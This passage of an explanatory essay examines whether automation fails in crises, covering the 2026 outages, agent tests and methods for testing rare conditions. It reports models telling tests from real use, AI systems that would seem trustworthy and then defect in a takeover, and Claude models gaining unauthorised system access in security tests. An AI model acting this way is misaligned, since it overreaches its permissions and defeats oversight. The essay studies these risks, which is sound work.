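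AI models had been finding software flaws faster than organisations could test the updates, or *patches*, that fix them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 170 flaws in October 2025 and about 1,400 a year later. If each patch had a one in a thousand chance of causing an outage, installing 170 would carry about a 16 per cent chance of at least one outage, and installing 1,400 about a 75 per cent chance. Patches can also interfere with one another. The number of possible pairs rises from about 14,000 with 170 patches to nearly a million with 1,400, so testers fall behind much faster than they would from the eightfold increase in patches alone.

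It is less certain that this caused the outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the failures at the NSA and the banks. Three unnamed people told the Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had said the same thing to members of Congress in private. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) made a narrower claim than that headline, saying that organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

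In public, the organisations gave more ordinary explanations. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists a months-old fix, a router installation, a disaster-recovery test and a software bug. Administration officials said the outages were not connected. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a theory that superintelligent AI was responsible, then dropped it and said the cause was new technology on old computers. The head of the FAA saw "zero evidence" that AI had anything to do with the grounded flights. By 17 November the FAA had stopped installing the routers but had not found the root cause (ABC News, *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop*, 2026).

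The patch explanation is therefore weakly supported for the FAA and fairly well supported for the banks and the NSA, though mostly by private statements. Kuo notes that three of the affected companies had early access to an Anthropic model that finds flaws. This adds little support, because the model went to large companies, whose outages are the ones that make national news.

Apart from Mullin, whose theory was short-lived, nobody in these accounts blames a decision by an AI agent. AI found the flaws, and organisations then installed patches they had not fully tested, at a pace their procedures had never had to handle. People may have relied heavily on AI to tell them what was wrong, but there is no evidence that they let software decide whether to install the patches. The episode supports a slightly different form of premise B, in which urgency itself reduces testing.

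Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update before installing it, because attackers can exploit a known flaw in the meantime. He compares a patch to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. Goldstein writes that the NSA told organisations to fix certain flaws in widely used website software immediately or go offline, and that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days.

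Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on the risk of an outage if it is installed now and the risk of a break-in if it is not. Suppose a week of testing would cut the chance that the patch causes an outage from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a break-in would cost ten times as much as an outage. Waiting is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than 0.1 percentage points. If attackers are already using the flaw, a week's delay would probably raise it by more than that.

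Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to let patches "bake in", waiting to see whether they broke anything for others before installing them. This works only if somebody else goes first. When everyone has to patch at once, every organisation is testing the patch, and a bad one can make many of them fail together.

### Why agent tests may not predict behaviour in a crisis

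Tests of agents usually cover a short stretch of work. Anthropic cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50 per cent success rate. Since people let Claude Code run alone for far shorter periods, Anthropic concludes that models can handle more freedom than people give them. That may be true of programming, where a person can reject a bad result, but a 50 per cent success rate would be terrible for repairs to a bank's live systems. METR's figure also measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent must keep working, so it doesn't show whether an agent would still make sensible decisions ten hours into an outage.

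The test environments are also simpler than real ones. With a single fault, every alert that matters has the same cause, whereas in SRE-Marathon's three applications, between 39 and 76 per cent of alerts could have come from more than one active fault. Some benchmarks also stop checking too soon. ITBench counts a problem as solved when its alert clears. Fu and colleagues kept checking and found 782 failed runs in which the agent's change was in place when it declared success but did not last through a restart or the next trigger. A company that chose its agent based on the quicker test could discover during its next outage that the agent's fixes don't last.

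A model may also behave differently because it can detect that it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. They tried to avoid this in their own benchmark by removing formatting and AI-sounding phrases from the instructions.

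If a model behaves more carefully when it thinks someone is evaluating it, a staged emergency will make it look safer than it would be in a real one. Nobody can tell from a good result alone whether that has happened.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and take a real emergency for a test. Real crises are full of strange coincidences and urgent demands, much like the scenarios that testers write, so an agent that had learned to spot tests by these signs might act as though nobody could get hurt. This is speculation, but the failure would appear only in the conditions where people most need the agent to work.

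## Could this pattern contribute to a catastrophe?

Society as a whole could recover from every failure described so far. After the flash crash of 2010, prices recovered within about half an hour and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. Some writers on AI think a future failure could kill most people or permanently deprive them of control over their own future. Three of their arguments resemble the pattern examined here, though each depends mainly on a different one of premises A, B and C.

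### A failure with nothing to fall back on

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines a society that leaves more and more of its work to AI, including policing, administration and the military. Now and then a system fails badly and people repair the damage. Eventually they depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail at once.

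Christiano expects such a failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Society is weakest at such times, so that is when it would first be unable to recover. These events also provide the initial shock that makes a few systems fail. Those failures push conditions further from the ones the other systems were trained on, so more systems fail, and frightened people make mistakes too.

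This argument depends mainly on premise C, that automation is more likely to fail in a crisis. It doesn't need premise A. If AI already does most of the work on an ordinary day, reliance can't rise much in an emergency, and the danger is that no fallback remains. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared the situation to delegating everything to 100 billion new employees. Nobody else could do their work, and they could stop anyone who tried to fire them.

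Whether a shock spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number, *k*, is below one, a shock that disables one system will on average disable

1 / (1 − k)

systems in total. The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Above one, the failures can keep spreading until they run out of systems to disable or someone stops them. An economy could go for decades with *k* at 0.5 and look robust, and then a crisis could raise *k* by bringing many systems close to their limits together. Nobody knows what *k* would be in an economy run largely by AI.

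There is evidence for the small-scale parts of this story. Operators get out of practice, systems do fail together, and the selling algorithm of 2010 did worse as the market moved away from its usual behaviour. But only argument supports the idea that failures could spread from one industry to the next and defeat every attempt at repair. Christiano also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one before the one they can't recover from. This is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to check, because a good record would be only weak evidence of safety. In the discussion below the post, Christiano wrote that people would probably avoid catastrophe.

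### Breakdown or takeover

The failures described so far could come from faulty machines, but Christiano adds that some of the systems may want influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well because doing so earns it more responsibility. If people then give more power to the systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain power. Such systems would cooperate until society could no longer recover from their failure, then stop because they would gain more from the aftermath than from continuing to cooperate.

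The difference between a plain malfunction and a takeover matters most afterwards. Survivors of a malfunction have broken machines and can start to rebuild, but survivors of a takeover face capable systems that work against them. A takeover might not need a crisis. Christiano describes military leaders who find that their order is ignored and that their response to the problem depends on the same machinery.

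The best objection to the takeover story came from a reader of the post, who argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. If every world leader launched a coup on the same day, the world might not recover, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate. Another reader answered that China's military commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without much coordination. The objector replied that coordination would be difficult among systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy among systems as powerful as countries. The disagreement depends on how many systems hold power and how much each one has, which nobody can observe yet. The objection also doesn't rule out a breakdown, because a malfunctioning system does not weigh what it could lose.

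Recent incidents don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. It also covers a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorised actions online. The company blamed its own operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This is more than a malfunction, but it isn't evidence that the models wanted lasting power.

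Relying on AI in a crisis makes both breakdowns and misbehavior more dangerous. A city that needs AI to restore its power supply suffers if the AI breaks down, and it cannot easily switch the AI off if the AI misbehaves.

### What makes failures correlated

Systems can fail together because they run on the same model, buy from the same supplier or react to the same event. A thousand companies that use one model share its weaknesses. A shared supplier can send them all a faulty update overnight. Even otherwise unrelated systems may face the same blackout or the same rush to install security patches. Such a rush probably contributed to some of the outages of November 2026.

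Safeguards can share causes of failure too. AI developers often combine several imperfect safety methods so that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of this approach depends on how far the failures of the methods are correlated. Suppose each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. In one case the failures are independent. In the other, a shared cause disables every safeguard 2 per cent of the time, and the remaining failures are independent:

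| Number of safeguards | All fail, independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

When safeguards share a cause of failure, a third or fourth adds almost no protection. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this, because each one fails 10 per cent of the time in both columns.

Using several different models is the obvious remedy, but models bought from different companies may not differ much, as the shared errors of the three AI weather models suggest. A spare copy of a model protects a hospital if a server fails, but the copy will make the same mistakes as the original and have the same aims. Paper records and staff who can work without the model protect against more kinds of failure, as long as the staff stay in practice.

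Slow physical processes also limit the damage. Electronic orders can empty a market in minutes, but shops take days to run out of food when distribution breaks down, which gives people time to organise deliveries by hand. This probably makes a sudden worldwide collapse less likely than the speed of software suggests. The delay helps only if someone notices the problem. The crew of the Royal Majesty had more than a day to correct their course but did not notice they were off it.

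### A trial that nobody can rehearse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make a more extreme argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument is about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people, and *alignment*, the work of making AI pursue what people intend. Its central step, set out in their online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After*, is that researchers can test an AI, watch it fail and correct it before it is able to kill everyone, but a failure after that would leave nobody to learn from it. Alignment methods therefore have to work in conditions where nobody has been able to test them thoroughly.

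This is the strongest form of premise B. Automation is tested little for blackouts and market crashes because crises are rare and tests cost money. Here it would not be tested at all, because a failed test would kill the testers.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. You could first make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job. You would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he would do with an army.

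They also consider several ways around the problem:

- Researchers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power. But an AI that can be fooled by fake weapons differs from one that understands real ones in detail.
- They could study an AI's internal workings and predict what it would do. The prediction would then depend on an untested theory of how its thinking changes as it grows more capable, or as it builds successors.
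- Several superintelligences could watch one another. That arrangement would also have to work the first time.

A later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, uses the loss of NASA's Mars Observer probe to show how a first attempt can fail despite careful preparation. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines during 11 months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had vacuum chambers on Earth and experience from earlier probes, but neither had reproduced the whole journey.

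Critics reply that AI improves gradually, with each model only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers can see whether good behaviour carries over and correct it if it doesn't. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* answers that even gradual progress ends at a point where people can no longer survive failures and learn from them.

The gradual path provides evidence, but perhaps not enough. If good behaviour has carried over through 20 successive models, the 1/(t + 2) rule gives a chance of about 4.5 per cent that it will not carry over to the next. That might be acceptable for an ordinary product, but not for a step that could kill everyone. Knowing why the behaviour carried over could justify a much lower figure than counting successes can. The rule also assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. They point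 out that Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions in a vast number of cases but fails near the speed of light. Small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, were the only warning.

Almost by definition, nobody can learn from a test that kills everyone. The rest of the case is much less secure. A review in Lawfare identifies three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and isn't. They have a stake in the dispute, since critics say their own work will destroy the world, but the complaint is largely fair. The examples of Bob, Newton and the space probe show that good results can fail to carry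 over, but not how often that happens with AI.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. Some AI weather systems kept much of their skill when forecasting record-breaking heat, while the selling algorithm of 2010 went badly wrong within minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that recognises it has new options and decides to behave differently, which neither the weather systems nor the algorithm could do. The finding that language models can often tell tests from real use is more relevant, because it means that one ability their argument relies on has been observed.

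### Leaving safety research to AI

Many researchers hope that AI will help solve the alignment problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical plan. Developers build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that the agents are not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective, and then give the agents a growing share of alignment research.

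Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could end in disaster even if no agent is scheming. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that people find hard to check, so honest agents could produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong. The developer would then mistakenly release a misaligned AI with harmful aims of its own.

A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that AI may speed up capabilities research, which creates the danger, more than the safety research that reduces it. Developers can judge progress in capabilities by fairly objective measures, such as revenue, and can try again when something fails. They can judge alignment only by human opinion, which may be mistaken.

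Premise A matters most here, because developers may rely on AI most when progress is fastest. Suppose 100 safety questions arise each month at an AI company, and its staff can settle 60 and leave 40 to AI. If progress doubles and 200 questions arise, the same staff still settle 60, and the share left to AI rises from 40 to 70 per cent, even if nobody trusts the AI more than before. The company could avoid this by hiring more people or slowing down, and it has more control over the speed of its research than a city has over a blackout.

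The strongest objection is that relying less on AI might be worse. If people can't keep up, the alternative to an imperfect AI assessment may be a hurried human one or none at all. Carlsmith thinks safely automating alignment research is very important and has a real chance of success, but lists many ways it could fail. A reader of Christiano's post expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to immediately use it to make better-aligned AI. That could work if each generation's errors are small and someone can find them, but it would fail if AI reviewers miss the same errors that AI researchers make.

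The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

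Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published estimate is of research speed and doesn't show what share of safety work people left to AI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models, found that measurement is also getting harder.

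Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains elements of all three arguments. It gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely, but lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It describes automated monitoring of the company's models and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. People outside the company also examined the report, so Claude's review doesn't show that the company depended on Claude's opinion.

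In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only a company's report can test its reasoning, but not the data behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

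## Can rare and new conditions be tested in advance?

Engineers can stage or simulate many crises, such as blackouts and software outages, but nobody can safely rehearse one as large as a takeover by superintelligent AI. How much engineers learn from a rehearsal depends on how closely it matches the real event.

### Testing crises on purpose

The simplest method is to run far more crisis cases than would occur in ordinary use. In the worked example, a tester ran 1,000 cases in proportion to how often each condition occurs, so only about 10 came from the crisis. Suppose she runs 500 calm cases and 500 crisis cases instead. If the system passes all 500 crisis cases, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in less than about 0.6 per cent of such cases. With only 10 crisis cases, all passed, she could only say that the failure rate was below 26 per cent.

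In exchange, she learns less about calm conditions, where the highest plausible failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. This is worthwhile if failures in a crisis do much more harm. Using the example's figures for reliance and harm per failure, the highest plausible harm per million decisions rises from about 1,200 to 2,400 in calm conditions but falls from about 47,000 to 1,100 in the crisis.

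The overall failure rate from such a test doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use until the tester reweights it. If the system fails on 0.1 per cent of calm cases and 5 per cent of crisis cases, she should expect about 0.5 calm failures and 25 crisis failures, or 2.55 per cent of the 1,000 cases. The average in real use is 0.149 per cent. To recover it, she weights each case by its condition's share of real use divided by its share of the test. A calm case then counts 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 times, a crisis case counts 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times, and the weighted failures come to 1.49 per 1,000. If she uses each condition's share of delegated decisions instead of its share of all decisions, she gets the reliance-weighted failure rate.

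Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. In general form,

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ fail(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where *fail* is 1 if the system fails on case *xᵢ* and 0 if it doesn't, *P* is how often that case occurs in real use, and *q* is how often the tester picks it. The estimate is right on average only if *q* is above zero for every case in which the system could fail. A condition that the tester never picks adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

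The tester also has to know *P*. If crises are twice as common as she thinks, they do twice as much harm as she estimates, and more crisis testing won't reveal the error. Fixed lists of scenarios have the same weakness. *TeraSim* (2025) points out that they cannot give a self-driving car's real crash rate because they don't reflect how often each situation occurs.

The larger difficulty is making the scenarios resemble the real crisis. Suppose a navigation app is useless without the mobile network, which fails in a fifth of real floods but in none of the 500 test floods. The app can pass every test and still fail in a fifth of real floods. The bound of 0.6 per cent on its failure rate was correct only for floods like those in the test.

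### Accelerated simulation

A car crash can depend on what several drivers do within a few seconds, so nobody can list all the dangerous cases in advance. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, oversampled dangerous moments instead of whole scenarios. Their method has four steps:

1. Use recordings of real traffic to work out how often drivers in a given position choose each of 33 manoeuvres, such as changing lane or braking by a certain amount. Simulated drivers then choose in the same proportions.
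2. At each moment, score every manoeuvre open to each nearby driver. The score is the probability that a driver would make the manoeuvre, multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. A rough stand-in for that car supplies the second probability.
3. Find the driver with the highest total score and make that driver's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while leaving some chance of normal behaviour. Everyone else drives as usual.
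4. Discount each crash by the amount that the simulator raised its probability.

If real drivers would cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times and the simulator makes simulated drivers do so half the time, a resulting crash counts as 0.0002 of a crash. When the simulator intervenes more than once in a run, it multiplies the weights for each intervention.

The simulator changed fewer than 2 per cent of the nearby drivers' manoeuvres. For one simulated self-driving car, it needed about 87,000 runs of 400 metres to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, compared with 44 million in ordinary simulated traffic. For a second car, it needed 23,000 runs instead of 141 million, making it about 6,000 times as fast. After discounting, the rates of all five types of crash matched those in ordinary simulation.

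Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when other drivers should challenge the car. They then tested a real car on a track among virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with more than 20 million on each to reach the same precision without accelerated testing.

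A test can produce many failures and still underestimate the crash rate. In one of their failed designs, the simulated drivers caused more and more crashes as training went on, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low, presumably because the drivers had learned to cause some kinds of crash and neglected others.

The method can also find faults that nobody was looking for. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on Autoware, an open-source driving system that they don't expect to match commercial robotaxis. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. The tests also showed that it stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

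All these tests look for rare events in ordinary conditions. The 2021 simulation used recordings from dry highways in daylight. The 2023 version varied the road layout and the other vehicles but not the weather, and Liu and colleagues assumed daytime driving under sunny or cloudy skies. The tests may include a driver cutting in dangerously, but never a citywide traffic light outage. The 2023 paper suggests that engineers could add weather by collecting large amounts of data, but such data is hardest to collect for the rarest conditions.

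Even for ordinary conditions, a realistic simulation has to be tuned using crash statistics. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that driving data contain too few dangerous events to reproduce real crash rates. They therefore made simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring car, and adjusted how often this happened until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. Their simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in reality, a close match that is partly the result of the tuning. A city after an earthquake would have hardly any crash statistics to use for tuning.

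Without such tuning, the errors can be enormous. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how far drivers' acceleration strayed from what a model predicted. Deviations of more than five standard deviations occurred, on average, about 71,000 times as often as a fitted normal distribution implied. They propose a different curve,

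share of deviations larger than σ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k)

in which *a* is positive and *k* is negative, so the share shrinks much more slowly as σ grows. With this curve, the average ratio of observed to predicted extremes was 0.88, where 1 would be perfect. This is a large improvement, but the data still come from ordinary traffic, so the curve describes unusual driving on ordinary days.

Simulated crashes can also be too violent. According to *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), existing simulations often leave out how drivers respond in an emergency when they realise they are in danger.

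Rare conditions can be worth testing even if most crashes happen in ordinary driving. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90 per cent of self-driving car crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a good reason to keep testing ordinary driving. But if unusual conditions make up 1 per cent of driving and produce 10 per cent of crashes, the crash rate in them is 11 times as high as in ordinary driving.

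### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Developers may test a language model on thousands of questions before millions of people ask it billions of questions. If one question in 100 million draws a harmful answer, even a test with a million questions will probably miss the problem, but ten billion questions from users will draw about 100 harmful answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that some questions come closer to causing a failure than others. For each test question, they estimate the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it never did so in the test, and convert *p* to a score:

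ψ = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where *S(ψ)* is the share of questions that score above ψ, and *a* is negative. Extending the line gives the highest score to expect among *n* questions:

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

The forecast is this score converted back into a probability. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a harmful answer rate of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this scale means each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a rate of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7 per cent. A developer who had seen no rate higher than one harmful answer in 10,000 could therefore forecast a rate more than 150 times higher.

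When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the example, that would put the true value between 0.17 and 17 per cent, which is precise enough for a warning but not for a safety limit. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst question's risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. The models were several generations older than today's, and no forecast extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test.

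The forecast assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when the sources differ, which is the case that matters most in a crisis. In a disaster, people may send kinds of messages that the test set lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic and forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. They explain that a line fitted to common inputs describes only common inputs. If a model's behaviour on common inputs contains little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

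They therefore changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly used a small sample of tasks to forecast the model's worst results on a large set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. On toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a median factor of 3.3 for one small model. The method is promising because it makes a good test result more informative. However, the model learns from the errors that rare kinds of input cause, so the training tasks must include those inputs, and the method can't prepare the model for a kind that nobody has collected.

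Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number of samples needed to estimate *p* by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results with the importance sampling formula. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

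Their results also show that asking a model once can miss rare harmful answers. When they put 313 harmful requests to one model, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them on a single try, but gave at least one to 74 per cent when they sampled 10,000 answers per request. Innocent changes of wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and people in an emergency probably won't phrase their questions the way a tester would.

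Researchers also need a fair way to compare such estimates. A common scoring method gives an infinite penalty if an event happens after its probability was estimated as exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work.

### Breaking things on purpose

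Engineers can also test a live system by deliberately causing faults in it, which they call *fault injection*. Netflix made the practice famous with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service. Engineers first choose measurements that show whether the service is healthy and predict that these will stay normal. They then cause a fault in a small part of the system, watch the measurements, and stop if customers suffer. If the service keeps working, they try a larger fault.

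A robotaxi company could have staged a surge in requests for remote help this way. In the earlier example, staff could clear 1,200 requests an hour and a citywide blackout raised the load to 1,500. If the company had run a drill at that rate with parked cars, then ten minutes into the drill a new request would have waited two and a half minutes. The company would have found the queue without blocking any streets. A short drill would not have shown what happens in the third hour, when stalled cars are blocking other cars and the staff are tired.

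Fault injection mainly tests machines, but the fallback often includes people. A disaster drill can measure how often those people fail in a crisis, which we need to know to compare them with automation. The result is only meaningful if they don't know exactly what is coming, because the airline pilots who handled familiar emergencies well did worse when the same events surprised them. The drill also has to include everyone the plan depends on. If the company answers its own test calls but never involves the city's dispatchers, it won't learn that the dispatchers would spend an hour on hold.

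Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. One failed drill may be enough to show what needs fixing, but a company that passes a drill every month for a year can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its plan fails less than about 22 per cent of the time.

### Running an agent in parallel

Another problem with staged emergencies is that an AI agent may behave differently if it recognizes the test. A company can instead run the agent during real emergencies without letting it act. The agent receives the same alerts as the engineers on call and records what it would do. Reviewers then compare its proposals with what the engineers did, ideally without knowing which came from whom.

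This would help settle the dispute between Tane and Hochstein over whether agents can recognise problems beyond their ability. A company could count the outages in which the agent would have made things worse, and how many of those times it would have called a person first.

Parallel running is slow, however. An agent would have to handle 59 serious outages without a failure to show that it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of them. A company with 20 serious outages a year would need about three years to collect that many, and by then it would probably have replaced the model several times.

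A second weakness is that the agent's actions have no effect. Once an engineer makes a different repair, the outage develops in response to that repair, and nobody learns what the agent's later steps would have led to. The selling algorithm of 2010 might have looked sensible in such a trial, because its sales would never have reached the market.

### Working backwards from a disaster

In a *reverse stress test*, analysts start with a ruinous outcome and look for what could cause it. Banks, for example, look for events that would put them out of business. An ordinary stress test starts with a cause that someone has already chosen, such as message traffic at twice a trading system's recent peak.

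Suppose the outcome is a half-hour wait for an emergency dispatcher who needs a stalled robotaxi moved, and that dispatchers share a queue with the cars. With the drill's numbers, the wait gets that long after two hours of overload, so planners should look for anything that could raise requests by half for two hours. A blackout, an earthquake, a faulty software update or a large public event could do it. The planners don't have to predict which will happen. They may also find a cheaper fix than preparing for each, such as giving dispatchers a separate line.

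Computers can do some of the searching for rare conditions. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that found that dense fog disabled a simulated car's perception and made the car stop mid-drive. In their 2023 experiments, Feng and colleagues rewarded a neural network for every crash. In one case, it made three cars surround the car under test and caused a crash.

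Such a search doesn't show how likely a failure is. In that example, the three drivers may never behave that way by accident. Jones and colleagues make the same point about language models, and add that a search can miss real dangers if researchers look in the wrong place. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore measures how much of the true variety of failures its generated failures cover, as well as how many runs end in a collision. But researchers can calculate coverage only where they can establish that variety by other means, which they can't do for a new kind of crisis.

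### What these methods miss

None of these methods can test a condition that nobody thought of and no search produced, but planners can sometimes estimate how often such conditions arise. Suppose a company has recorded 40 outages, 12 of them of a kind that occurred only once. A rule devised by Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good gives the chance that the next outage will be of a new kind as about 12 in 40, or 30 per cent. This estimate depends on how the company sorts its outages into kinds, and it assumes that future outages will come from the same sources as past ones. Still, a company with a figure this high should not assume that its list of scenarios is nearly complete.

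Automation can also cause the crisis, and testing one system alone may not reveal it. The driving simulations above put a single automated car among simulated human drivers, but in San Francisco hundreds of cars with the same software competed for the same staff. Testers can simulate many copies together, but they also have to model how other people and machines would respond, and for a new technology there may be no record of those responses.

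Companies sometimes try to fill such gaps with data from normal operation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that records kept for monitoring or regulation often can't support the comparisons people draw from them. The recorded event may not measure the ability in question. As with accident reports, a count of failures may leave out the number of chances to fail. The recorded conditions may differ from those the claim covers, and whoever keeps the records decides what goes into them.

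The 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues contains an example of the first problem. It compares crashes with disengagements, which are occasions when automated driving stopped during testing. The paper cites about 20 disengagements per million miles for a leading self-driving car and about 1.9 crashes per million miles for human drivers, in support of the view that self-driving cars were much less safe. But a driver who takes over as a precaution hasn't crashed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge criticism of the disengagement rate and defend it as arguably the only public measure for comparing different self-driving cars, which doesn't justify comparing it with a crash rate.

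Waymo's count of the dark traffic signals its cars have crossed includes the successes, but even that count is evidence about the cars, not about how the company handles a citywide blackout.

### What a test report can claim

A report should give a separate result for each regime and allow for a verdict other than pass or fail. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) do this for medical prediction software in *RISED*, which gives a range of uncertainty for each result and adds the verdict "inconclusive". They tested a model on records of about 99,000 hospital stays by patients with diabetes. Its predictions hardly changed when the same information was coded differently, but small changes to the cut-off for flagging patients altered the decision for up to 49 per cent of them.

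For an invented robotaxi service that must fail on no more than 1 per cent of cases, such a report might look like this:

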